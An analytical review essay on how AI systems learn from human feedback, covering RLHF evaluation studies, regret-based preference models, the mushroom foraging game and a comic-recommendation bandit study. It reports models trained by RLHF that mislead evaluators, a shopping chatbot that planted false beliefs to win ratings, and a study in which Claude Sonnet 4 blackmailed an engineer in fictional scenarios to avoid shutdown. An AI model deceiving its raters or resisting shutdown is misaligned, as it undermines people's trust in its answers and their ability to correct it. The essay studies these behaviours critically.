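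The same problem can arise with language models when a wrong answer looks right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story, while ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. After RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, although it was hardly more often correct. They approved 41 percent of wrong story answers before RLHF and 65 percent after it. With a different reward model, the figure rose from 47 percent to 70 percent.

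Researchers often cited this as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and challenged that reading in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The stories used in training had been cut so short that the model usually couldn't have determined the answer. The reward model was given no story, so it could reward an argument for sounding convincing but not for being true. When they supplied full stories and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. However, they reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study.

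In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say that such cuts are common in training software and that withholding the story imitates evaluators who have no time to check long documents. Some evaluators do lack that time, but a developer would normally try to give a reward model the information it needs. The experiment still shows that people approve wrong answers more often when training has made those answers more persuasive, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this result.

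A shopping experiment is closer to Elfie's cliff because the mistaken belief is about what will happen next. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one chatbot on ratings given right after a conversation and another on ratings given after the customer learned whether the product met their needs. A language model played the customer during training. The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with the chatbots for products with particular features, such as an 8K screen.

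People gave both chatbots about 3.7 out of 5 right after the conversation. Once buyers learned whether the product had the feature they needed, the average rating of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings fell to 2.65, while the other's stayed at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64 percent for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 23 percent for the other. In their immediate ratings, people therefore rewarded an outcome they expected but did not get. This supports the claim that feedback depends on what people believe, and the experiment includes a training stage that the Elfie experiment lacks. However, the chatbot itself created the false beliefs, no money changed hands, and the training feedback came from a simulated customer.

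The largest body of evidence comes from a public website where people put their own questions to two anonymous AI search systems and vote for the better answer. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports 12,652 votes collected in seven weeks. The team used a language model to check, in about 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285 respectively. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a one-unit lead in either kind of citation would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50 percent to about 57 percent.

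One explanation is that voters assumed the citations supported the claims. But the researchers did not ask voters what they believed, and answers with more citations may have been better in other ways. More expert evaluators may also be harder to mislead. *SciArena* (2025) found a clear preference for relevant, correctly attributed citations on a similar site for scientific questions. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons that 102 researchers with access to the cited sources made on that site. These evaluators preferred answers that drew on more varied sources but contained fewer citations overall.

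None of these language-model studies tests the mistake in the Elfie experiment, a wrong belief about how an environment responds to actions. That mistake could matter for AI agents that work on people's computers. A programmer who wrongly thinks a file-deleting command can be undone might approve an agent's plan to run it, and a reward model trained on such approvals could learn to rate deleting files as acceptable. To test this, researchers would need to measure what programmers believe about such commands, correct the beliefs of a random half, and compare the agents trained on each group's feedback.

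## How people compare two paths in a gridworld

Even someone who understands an environment perfectly has to turn what they want into a choice between two paths, and a learning algorithm needs an assumption about how they do it. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two paths' scores into a probability of choosing one over the other, but it doesn't specify what people are scoring. Most researchers have assumed that people add up the reward along each path. If people consider something else, such as where the path leads, the algorithm will draw wrong inferences even from honest, well-informed labels.

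### Reward collected and opportunity missed

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared two accounts of what people score. The usual account is partial return, the total reward the agent collects during the stretch of behaviour that the person sees. If R(A) is the reward collected along path A, the score that goes into the Bradley-Terry formula is:

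score(A) = R(A)

The rival account is regret, the amount by which a path falls short of the best available behaviour. Less regret is better, so the score is regret with a minus sign. When every action has a certain result, the formulas are:

regret(A) = V(start of A) − (R(A) + V(end of A))

score(A) = −regret(A)

V is the value of a square, the total reward an agent would collect from there if it acted as well as possible. A path without mistakes has zero regret, and each mistake increases the regret.

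Suppose each step costs 1 point and two three-step paths start on the same square, which is worth 10. One path heads towards the goal and ends on a square worth 13, while the other heads away and ends on a square worth 7. Both have a partial return of −3, so the partial return account predicts that people will split 50–50. The path towards the goal has a regret of 10 − (−3 + 13) = 0, and the other has a regret of 10 − (−3 + 7) = 6, so the regret account predicts that people will choose the path towards the goal about 99.8 percent of the time.

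The accounts can also predict different preferences when a path leads to danger. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash but has lost no points because the clip ends before the impact. In the other, the car escapes with a scrape and loses a few points. Someone comparing the clips by partial return would prefer the one where the car is about to crash, while someone comparing them by regret would prefer the one where it escapes.

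When luck affects the outcome, a more general version of regret measures how good the decision was, regardless of luck. A winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but buying it may still have been a bad decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and on how researchers ask the question.

Partial return also has a mathematical weakness. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change its predictions when the two paths are equally long, but it can reverse what the agent should do. An agent that loses a point with each step should hurry to the goal, but one that gains a point with each step should stay away from the goal forever if reaching it ends the game. Knox and colleagues proved that, given unlimited labels, those based on regret always identify a reward function with the right optimal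 behaviour, while those based on partial return sometimes don't.

### The delivery game

To test which account fits real people, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. The instructions gave rewards in dollars and said the aim was to make as much money as possible. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either one ended the trip. Each step cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Coins added $1 and roadblocks subtracted $1. After some practice, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths, typically three steps long.

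The researchers collected data from 143 people. They removed 58 for doing poorly on a test of the rules and another 35 for preferring a path that hit a sheep to one that did not. The remaining 50 people supplied 1,812 labels.

Knox and colleagues measured how well each account fit people's choices using cross-entropy, which is higher when the account gives a lower probability to the choice a person made. The last column below converts each cross-entropy into the typical probability the account gave to people's actual choices.

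| Account | Penalty (lower is better) | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| Reward, start and end weighted freely | 0.55 | 58% |

Regret fits the labels better than partial return does, but neither predicts individual labels well. The researchers included many pairs of paths for which the two accounts make different predictions. This was a sensible way to tell the accounts apart, but it may have made the difference in fit larger than it would be for an ordinary mix of paths.

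The evidence is stronger for the more modest claim that people look beyond the reward collected. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the path that did more to improve the van's position. In the freely weighted account in the last row, if the reward along the path has a weight of 1, the value of the end square has a weight of 0.94 and the value of the start square −0.53. Regret requires weights of 1 and −1, while partial return requires zero for both. So people gave the end square almost as much weight as regret implies, but gave the start square only about half the weight it implies.

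The researchers then learned reward functions from the labels and tested the behaviour each one produced. On their scale, 0 is moving at random and 1 is the best possible behaviour. With the first batch of 1,437 labels, the method that assumed regret scored 0.999 and the method that assumed partial return scored −12.7.

We can learn little from that collapse about how people judge paths. In the first batch, the two paths in a pair always had the same number of moves before the trip ended, so the labels could not show whether an extra move was good or bad. The partial return method also did badly without this information when a computer generated labels that followed partial return. To help the method, Knox and colleagues collected more labels, including some for pairs in which one path ended early.

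With the combined data, both methods produced near-optimal behaviour (a score above 0.9) whenever they had about 180 labels or more, though regret still scored slightly higher in almost every test. With 18 to 90 labels, regret reached near-optimal behaviour more often. When the learned reward functions were tested on 100 other maps with the same rewards, regret did better at some training sizes and about the same at others.

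In this game, the main practical benefit of assuming regret was that the method needed fewer labels, and they could be chosen less carefully. But computation was slower, because the method has to estimate the best available behaviour as it learns. That estimate is easy to make on a small grid but much harder in a complicated environment.

All these scores measure behaviour against the rewards the researchers taught participants. The experiment therefore tests whether an algorithm can recover a known goal from people's labels, not whether it can discover the goals people bring to a task themselves.

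### Training people to fit the formula

If people's labels don't match the formula, researchers can change the formula or try to change the labels. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change the labels in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised 2026). They used the same delivery game and compared each intervention with a control group.

| Intervention | People in each group | Did labels move towards partial return? | Did labels move towards regret? | Behaviour learned, compared with control |
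|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the computed quantity | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes | Better for both |
| Training, then labeling in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes | Worse for partial return, better for regret |
| Training, then labeling in a new game | 10 | Yes | No | Better for both |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Slightly | Not reliably | Better for both |

In the display experiment, people saw the partial return or regret of each path while choosing, but weren't told to use it. Their labels became more consistent with whichever quantity they saw. This shows that a display can influence people's labels, but showing these quantities isn't a practical method, because computing them requires the reward function that the labels are supposed to reveal.

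Training doesn't have that problem if people can learn the rule in one setting and use it in another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to calculate one of the quantities and choose by it, then gave them practice pairs with feedback. When participants then labeled new pairs from the delivery game, their choices followed the rule they had learned. But the question on the screen also changed. People trained in partial return were asked which path had the highest "score so far", so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the training from that of the question.

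In the follow-up, people received the same training but then moved to a new game with different rewards, in which they guided a spaceship to Earth past asteroid fields and space junk. Training in partial return carried over to the new game, but training in regret did not. The choices of people trained in regret fitted the regret account slightly worse than the control group's did, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

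Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue was the cause. Calculating regret means working out the best route from the end of each path, whereas calculating partial return only requires adding up points. On a seven-point scale of how hard it was to stay focused, people trained in regret averaged 2.4 and people trained in partial return averaged 1.2. The regret group also rated their skill at the calculation lower, at 4.6 against 6.0. Another possible explanation is that the control group's labels already fitted regret fairly well, which left less room to improve. With ten people in each group, the study was too small to show which explanation is right, and it could have missed a modest effect.

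Even so, the algorithm learned better behaviour from the regret-trained group's labels than from the control group's, which would be surprising if the training hadn't changed how people chose. The training may have improved the labels in a way the measure of fit missed. The result may also be due to chance, since the researchers judged the differences in learned behaviour by eye and did not test them statistically.

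Rewording the question was the easiest intervention and had the weakest effects. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved labels slightly towards partial return. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" did not reliably move them towards regret. In a version with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, the researchers also asked which path people would "prefer to start with". They wanted people to judge each path by its outcome, including luck, but the only statistically reliable shift was towards regret, which ignores luck. The wording of a question can therefore affect labels in ways its designers don't expect.

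Exclusions make the smaller experiments harder to interpret. In the first training experiment, the researchers removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. They recruited replacements, but the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

A deeper concern is that training people to follow a rule can make their labels fit an algorithm's assumption better while expressing their own judgement less. People trained in partial return followed it closely, but when asked how often they agreed with it, they gave an average of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for people trained in regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they want to change only how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. They can check whether the algorithm recovers the goal in the delivery game because the researchers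 supplied it, but they would have no such check with chatbot answers.

### Chatbot answers without a true reward

Knox and colleagues could calculate what each account predicted because they had written the rewards and could work out the best route from every square. Nobody has a true reward function for chatbot answers or can list the best possible continuations of a conversation, so researchers can't repeat the delivery experiment with answers in place of paths.

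Training labelers would also be harder. They would have to learn a rule in a game with known rewards and then apply it to legal advice or computer code. The training in regret did not carry over even from a van game to a spaceship game, which is a much smaller change.

For most current chatbot labels, though, the choice between the accounts matters less than it does on a grid, because labelers usually compare single answers, which amount to one-step paths. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that the usual training procedure is then the same under either account. The algorithm fits a score to each answer, and the score can represent either the answer's immediate reward or how far it falls short of the best answer.

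Developers commonly train a chatbot to maximize the score of each reply, without counting the scores of later replies. Whether this makes sense depends on what the scores measure. If they measure immediate reward, the training is short-sighted, because it undervalues a clarifying question that gives the user nothing yet but may lead to much better advice. If they reflect regret, labelers have already taken the rest of the conversation into account, and choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. The gridworld results make it plausible that labelers look ahead in this way. But participants in the delivery game had learned the rewards and could see the whole map, while a chatbot labeler has to guess how the conversation will go.

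Researchers disagree about which future a labeler has in mind. The regret formula assumes that the agent will behave perfectly after the path ends. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) instead measures regret using the behaviour of the agent that produced the path, which may be far from perfect. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes that people judge a path by the reward collected so far plus their own estimate of the reward to follow. That estimate may rest on a false belief, as in the Elfie experiment. These possible futures may be nearly the same on a small grid but very different in a long conversation or a week of programming by an AI agent.

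Assuming the wrong account may still do little harm. In the 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues generated labels according to regret and trained an algorithm on them that assumed partial return. This mistake changed the quality of the final behaviour in only 75 of 1,080 runs on small gridworlds. In nearly all of those 75, the agent never finished the task if it could gain points by going round in a loop, and always finished if every loop lost points, even when finishing was a mistake. The low rate of harm helps explain why methods that assume partial return have worked well in practice. The researchers still warn against relying on that assumption, because it can give an agent an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of a task. Their labels came from a program, so the runs show what would happen if people followed regret exactly, which the delivery experiment suggests they don't.

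### The few studies outside gridworlds

Researchers have rarely tested regret-like accounts on language-model or robot data, and nobody seems to have directly compared how well regret and partial return predict people's labels in those settings. The nearest language-model study is about training. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) introduces RePO, a method that treats labels as judgements of regret, and compares it with several alternatives. These include DPO, a common method that trains a model directly on preference labels, and KTO, which draws on psychological research about how people weigh gains and losses.

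On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers, the larger of two small models won 60.1 percent of comparisons after training with RePO, 44.5 percent with DPO, and 63.9 percent with KTO. KTO is based on a different view of human judgement from RePO. The preference data were synthetic, and other language models had written the answers in the roughly 16,000 training pairs.

RePO also beat DPO on most mathematics tests, where the training labels recorded which solution was correct. Those labels involved no human judgement, so the improvement there can't have come from a better account of how people choose. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research to argue that people compare what happened with what could have happened, but their experiments test a training method, not that claim.

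*Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a small robotics study in which five volunteers compared animated clips of behaviour, with each clip's total reward shown above it as a tiebreaker. In one kind of comparison, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total, because behaviour that scores well can still look clumsy or indirect. This counts against partial return, but it doesn't show that regret explains the preferences better. An indirect movement might have high regret, or the volunteers might have disliked how it looked. Neither formula would capture that dislike unless the reward function included appearance.

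## Mushroom foraging and the choice between instructions and descriptions

Preference labels don't show why a person prefers one option to another. People can also describe what they want in words, which can cover situations that haven't come up yet. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) examines when it is better to tell an AI agent what to do and when to tell it what is valuable.

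In the mushroom foraging game, a guide who knows what every mushroom is worth advises a tourist who doesn't. A mushroom's value is the sum of its colour (green +2, red 0, blue −2) and its texture (spotted +1, solid 0, striped −1). This gives nine kinds, from spotted green at +3 to striped blue at −3. Each patch holds three different kinds, and the tourist picks one. The guide sees only the first patch and can send only one message. An instruction names a mushroom to take, such as "take the spotted green one". A description gives the value of one feature, such as "green is worth +2".

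Formally, this is a bandit problem whose options change from patch to patch. The number of patches the tourist will visit, called the horizon, represents the agent's autonomy. The tourist is under close supervision if they visit only one patch, but they have to choose alone if they go on to others.

### Why more patches favour descriptions

An instruction earns more points than a description when the tourist faces a single choice that is known in advance. Suppose the first patch holds a spotted green mushroom (+3), a solid green one (+2) and a spotted red one (+1), and the tourist takes every message literally. The instruction "Take the spotted green one" earns 3 points. After the description "Green is worth +2", the tourist knows to pick a green mushroom but not which one, and so earns 2.5 on average. "Spotted is worth +1" earns an average of 2.

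Later patches are random. A spotted green mushroom appears in a third of them, and there the instruction earns 3 again. In the rest, the tourist has nothing to go on and picks at random among kinds worth −0.375 on average:

instruction: (1/3 × 3) + (2/3 × −0.375) = 0.75 per later patch

The description helps whenever there is any green mushroom, which is true of 64 of the 84 possible patches. Green mushrooms are worth 2 on average, and a random pick from a patch without one is worth −1:

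description: (64/84 × 2) + (20/84 × −1) ≈ 1.29 per later patch

| Patches visited | Total from "take the spotted green one" | Total from "green is worth +2" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 3.79 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 6.36 |

Sumers and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations covering all 84 possible first patches. Instructions yielded the maximum possible average of 1.75 when there was only one patch, and descriptions yielded more at longer horizons. Descriptions came close even for one patch, because a single feature often picks out the best of three mushrooms. With five mushrooms in each patch, instructions had a larger advantage at short horizons.

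The result depends partly on how the game is built. A mushroom's value is the sum of its features' values, so a fact about green holds for every green mushroom. If striped green mushrooms were deadly, "green is worth +2" would be dangerous advice. The literal tourist is also unusually obtuse. Most people told to take a spotted green mushroom would guess that green or spots were good if they couldn't find one.

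### A listener that infers the guide's intent

The researchers therefore designed a second listener, which they call pragmatic, that makes such guesses. It relies on the kind of reasoning people use when Alice says she ate some of the cookies. Listeners conclude that she didn't eat them all, because otherwise she would have said so. The pragmatic listener works in three steps:

1. It considers every possible set of feature values. With five possible values for each of six features, there are 15,625 sets.
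2. For each set, it calculates how likely a helpful guide would be to send this message about this patch.
3. It gives more probability to the sets that make the message likelier, and chooses mushrooms accordingly.

The listener doesn't know how many patches the guide has in mind, so it averages over several horizons (H):

P(values | message, patch) ∝ Σ P(message | values, patch, H) × P(H) × P(values)

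Guides with a short horizon tend to give instructions, so the listener takes an instruction as a sign that the guide was thinking mainly about the present patch, and generalizes from it cautiously.

*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, an earlier paper by the same team (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), presented this game and listener using only simulations, which it described as an important limitation. In those simulations, a listener that assumed too long a horizon inferred too much from the guide's message and did worse than a literal listener. *How to talk so AI will learn* added human guides.

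The team recruited 119 people online and analysed the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each acted as a guide and advised 28 tourists, which produced 2,772 messages. Guides saw the first patch and knew how many more the tourist would visit (zero, one or three). They picked their messages from menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions, and never found out what the tourists chose.

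Guides mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to those visiting two or four. More than 90 percent of guides used both. The shift between one patch and two was strong, while the shift between two and four was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

This is good evidence that people can adapt their advice to an agent's autonomy, but weaker evidence that they do so unprompted, because guides were told about the two kinds of message, called "instructing" and "teaching". They were also told that a tourist would choose at random if the named mushroom was missing, which is the main reason to prefer descriptions for a long trip.

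The tourists were computer programs, so the researchers could give the same human messages to different listeners. In the table below, a listener that picked at random would average 0 in later patches, and one that knew every value would average 1.75. The last column comes from a second simulation, in which each listener also learned from the mushrooms it picked.

| Listener | Average reward in later patches | Reward lost over 25 choices, compared with the best choices |
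|---|---|---|
| No advice | not measured | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes one patch | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes four patches | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the true number | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the number | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Inferring the guide's intent helped, and the benefit doesn't seem to come from tuning. The researchers set one parameter, how reliably guides pick the best message, by trying ten values on the same data. With nine of the ten values, the listener in the last row averaged at least 0.91.

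Inference raised the average reward by 0.42 when the guide had given an instruction and lowered it by 0.07 when the guide had given a description. In the model, guides exaggerate, for instance by claiming that spots are worth +2, because that steers the tourist more firmly. Real guides almost always gave the true value, so the listener discounted accurate descriptions. A listener that inferred intent from instructions but took descriptions literally would have earned an average reward of about 0.97.

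### A claim of real-world applicability

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun et al., 2024) adapts the mushroom task to get more information from preference labels. It asks people which of two mushrooms they prefer, which they prefer on each feature, and which features mattered to the choice. The method treats any feature a person doesn't mention as irrelevant. If someone prefers a small green mushroom to a large blue one and mentions only colour, the method swaps the sizes and adds a label in which a large green mushroom is preferred to a small blue one. If a person mentions only one of six features, their answer can produce up to 31 extra labels.

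In simulations, this method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than a method using ordinary preference labels, especially when only one of the six features mattered. The researchers then ran a study with 36 online workers, 12 for each of three kinds of question, and found a similar pattern. The paper's abstract describes this study as validating the method's "real-world applicability".

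The study supports a narrower claim, that real people can answer these questions well enough for the method to work. Peng and colleagues gave participants the reward functions, taught them to calculate each mushroom's tastiness, and asked them to label pairs accordingly. Someone who has just read that only colour counts will mention only colour, so the assumption that unmentioned features are irrelevant was almost certain to hold. That assumption is much less reliable when people describe their own preferences, because they also leave out things they forget or take for granted. A traveller who chooses a flight for its price may not mention safety, and the method would then create labels in which safety makes no difference.

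The paper's other test used descriptions of flights that people had written in their own words for an earlier study. The language was more natural, but the preferences were still assigned at random. One participant wrote, "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops", a combination few travellers would want.

Peng and colleagues also report that the full set of questions was not significantly more frustrating or time-consuming than simple comparisons. With 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a difference. The group that compared features without describing them did take significantly longer than the group that only compared mushrooms. The full set included the same feature questions, so it should have taken at least as long. This pattern is hard to explain except by chance or by differences between the people in each group.

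### When people have to describe their own preferences

In both mushroom studies, as in the delivery game, researchers gave participants the values they were to express. Sumers and colleagues quizzed their guides on the value of every feature, ended the experiment early for anyone who failed, and let the rest look up the values at any time. Outside the laboratory, people have to work out what they care about and then put it into words.

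In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested how well people do this. They asked 267 online participants to choose between two lotteries 13 times, then to write instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. Participants then made 13 new choices. The researchers had Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 predict these new choices from different kinds of information, and measured how many it got right.

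| What the AI received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| A description that an AI wrote from those 13 choices | 73% |

Two well-chosen earlier choices were enough to match the written instructions. The AI-written descriptions did nearly as well as the choices themselves, so words can apparently express these preferences, and Ellis and Huang conclude that people have difficulty articulating them. Effort may also have mattered, since the AI's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters and people's averaged 239. The quality of the AI's writing mattered too. When the researchers repeated the analysis with another model, GPT-5.4, its descriptions did no better than people's own.

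Choices outperformed instructions mainly among people whose preferences were harder to summarize. Some people prefer a sure prize to an 80 percent chance of a larger one, but also prefer a 20 percent chance of the larger prize to a 25 percent chance of the smaller. The second pair is the first with every probability divided by four, so the standard economic theory of choice under risk rules out this combination. Instructions and choices did about equally well among people who never made such reversals, but choices led by about seven percentage points among those who made the most. Mushroom values are a simple sum, so people should find this kind of preference easiest to describe.

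Participants were also poor judges of which kind of information suited them. When Ellis and Huang let them choose which kind the AI should use, 56 percent of those for whom the choice made a difference picked the better one, which was not reliably more than chance.

These findings qualify the foraging result without contradicting it. A past choice resembles an instruction, since both show the preferred action in one situation, and the pragmatic listener gained most when it inferred values from instructions. The lottery experiment likewise suggests that an AI can learn a lot from specific cases if it infers the values behind them, but it casts doubt on the assumption that people can describe those values accurately.

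The gap was small, however, at about 0.4 of a question out of 13. The test also favoured past choices, because it counted later choices of the same kind as correct. Someone who wants the highest average payout but often miscalculates it would write good instructions and still make choices that don't match them. The new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, so the experiment did not test the foraging theory's prediction that descriptions help most when future situations are unlike the present one. It was another toy task, with small stakes and a known set of options.

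There is some evidence that people know their own preferences better than their writing suggests. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, then rated how much each of nine attributes had influenced them. The average correlation between these ratings and the weights a model inferred from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films (1 would be perfect agreement). Many people had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the correlations only slightly. The researchers had listed the attributes in advance, so participants didn't have to think of them or find words for them. People might therefore describe their preferences better on a form with sliders than in an empty text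 box.

Even accurate descriptions help only if the listener understands them. The guide and tourist in the foraging game agree on what "green" means, but chatbot users ask for qualities such as "factual" or "creative", which have no agreed measure. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed a dataset in which 1,396 paid participants stated how much they valued seven such qualities and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. On average, people who gave a quality high priority did not reliably give higher ratings to responses with text features meant to measure it, such as a high density of numbers and names for factual content. They did give higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on that quality. So their stated priorities were related to their ratings, but simple measures of the text failed to capture the relationship.

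More concrete requests were easier to connect to behaviour. For example, people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ratings. But overall, knowing about the individual improved predictions of which response they would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points.

### Advice written once for many tasks

No study of AI systems in ordinary use appears to have directly tested whether descriptions of what people value work better than instructions as agents become more autonomous. The nearest realistic case is the context file, a document that software developers write once for AI coding agents to read before each task. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 real software projects, with and without the developers' context files.

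The files raised the agents' success rate by about 2.4 percent on average, which could easily be due to chance, and increased costs by up to 19 percent. Agents did follow the files' instructions. For example, they used uv, an installation tool, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Many of the files also contained overviews of the project, but these did not help agents find the relevant code faster. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no measurable benefit in a test of two agents, and attributed this to agents failing tasks because they lacked programming skill, not knowledge of the project.

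Agents acted on instructions and gained nothing from descriptions, which seems to reverse the foraging result. But the overviews described code, which an agent can explore for itself, rather than what the developers valued. The tourist has no source of information beyond what they are given. Gloaguen and colleagues also measured success with automated tests, which can't measure whether a developer would have liked the result.

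An experiment on training offers a closer comparison, though only by analogy. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Anthropic on fictional scenarios in which a model could pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of them. Training it on similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the example answers also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

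The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. Three million tokens of these conversations (a token is about the size of a short word) worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate, broader audit. As in the foraging game, teaching the reasons behind good actions worked better in new situations than teaching the actions alone.

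The resemblance ends there. The training material consisted of thousands of worked examples rather than a one-line message, and its quality mattered a lot. When the researchers left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent. Claude also wrote both kinds of training material, so the experiment can't show whether people could put their own principles into words.

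## A bandit study of whether people's preferences stay fixed

In the foraging game, a spotted green mushroom is worth three points no matter how many the tourist has already picked, but people's enjoyment usually changes with repetition. The tenth comic strip from a series may be less fun than the first, or more fun if the humour takes getting used to. A system that learns from people's ratings therefore needs to detect whether an old rating still describes what a person wants.

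### Why bandit algorithms assume fixed rewards

Researchers often model a recommender system, software that picks what to show each user, as the player in a bandit task. Each kind of content is an option, and the user's response is the reward. Standard algorithms assume that an option's rewards always come from the same distribution, so its average never changes. Theorists judge an algorithm by how far it falls short of always choosing the best option. They call this shortfall regret, though it differs from the regret of a path in the delivery game:

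regret = T × μ* − expected total reward

T is the number of choices, and μ* is the highest average reward of any option. The best algorithms keep regret roughly proportional to √T. Quadrupling the number of choices doubles the total regret, so the regret per choice halves.

This guarantee can fail if the averages move. Suppose a reader rates the first family comic 7 and each later one 0.2 points lower, but always rates office comics 6. An algorithm that tries each genre once and commits to the higher-rated one will keep showing family comics. Over the next 20 comics, the ratings fall from 6.8 to 3 and total 98. Office comics would have totaled 120, and switching to them after five more family comics would have totaled 122. Algorithms that keep learning do better, but many of them average all of an option's past ratings, so they respond slowly to a decline. A chatbot's reward model has a similar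 weakness if it fits one set of scores to labels that people gave months apart.

### Fifty comics in two orders

*A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption that preferences stay fixed, using five comic series, each from a different genre. Online workers read 50 comics and rated their enjoyment of each from 1 to 9. The researchers analysed 316 people who passed attention checks, but most read comics that they or an algorithm had chosen. The test depends on the 78 who followed one of two set orders. Forty had a cycling order, which changed genre with every comic, and 38 had a repeating order, with ten comics from one genre before the next began.

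Both groups read the same 50 comics. If each genre's average is fixed, the two orders should produce about the same ratings. In the table below, a positive number means people rated the genre higher in the cycling order.

| Genre | All 78 readers | Heavy readers | Light readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.29 | −0.39 | 0.78 |
| Gag | 0.13 | −0.56 | 0.64 |
| Office | 0.05 | −0.65 | 0.55 |
| Political, conservative | 0.45 | −0.69 | 1.27 |
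| Political, liberal | 0.57 | −0.66 | 1.48 |

The largest difference among all readers was 0.57 points, with a 95 percent interval of 0.30 to 0.84. Liu and colleagues also count the differences for conservative political comics and family comics as statistically significant, but they accepted a 10 percent risk of at least one false positive across the five genres. The family result would not be significant at the more usual 5 percent. In every genre, heavy readers, who read comics every day, preferred the repeating order, while light readers preferred the cycling order.

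### Whether 78 readers are enough

To calculate the intervals, Liu and colleagues resampled individual ratings as though each came from a different person. But one person's ratings tend to be similar, because some people score everything generously and others harshly. The two groups' 3,900 ratings therefore contain much less information than ratings from 3,900 different people would, and correct intervals would probably be wider.

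The published totals allow a rough estimate of how much wider. For the cycling group, the paper gives a range of 216 to 417 for the sum of a reader's 50 ratings. That is far too wide to be the uncertainty in an average over 40 people, so it probably describes how much individuals differed. If so, people's average ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, and the 95 percent margin for a difference between the two groups is:

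1.96 × 1 × √(1/40 + 1/38) ≈ 0.44

The cycling order's average lead across the five genres was only 0.30, which could easily be chance. The interval for the liberal political comics would run from about 0.1 to 1.0, and it may be wider because political cartoons probably divide readers more than comics in general do.

The p-values are also puzzling. Liu and colleagues describe a test that shuffled whole participants between the groups, which would account for people's scoring habits. Yet the p-value for family comics, 0.025, is exactly what the interval based on separate ratings implies. If scoring habits vary as much as the totals suggest, shuffling participants should have given a p-value closer to 0.2. The data are public, so other researchers could check this.

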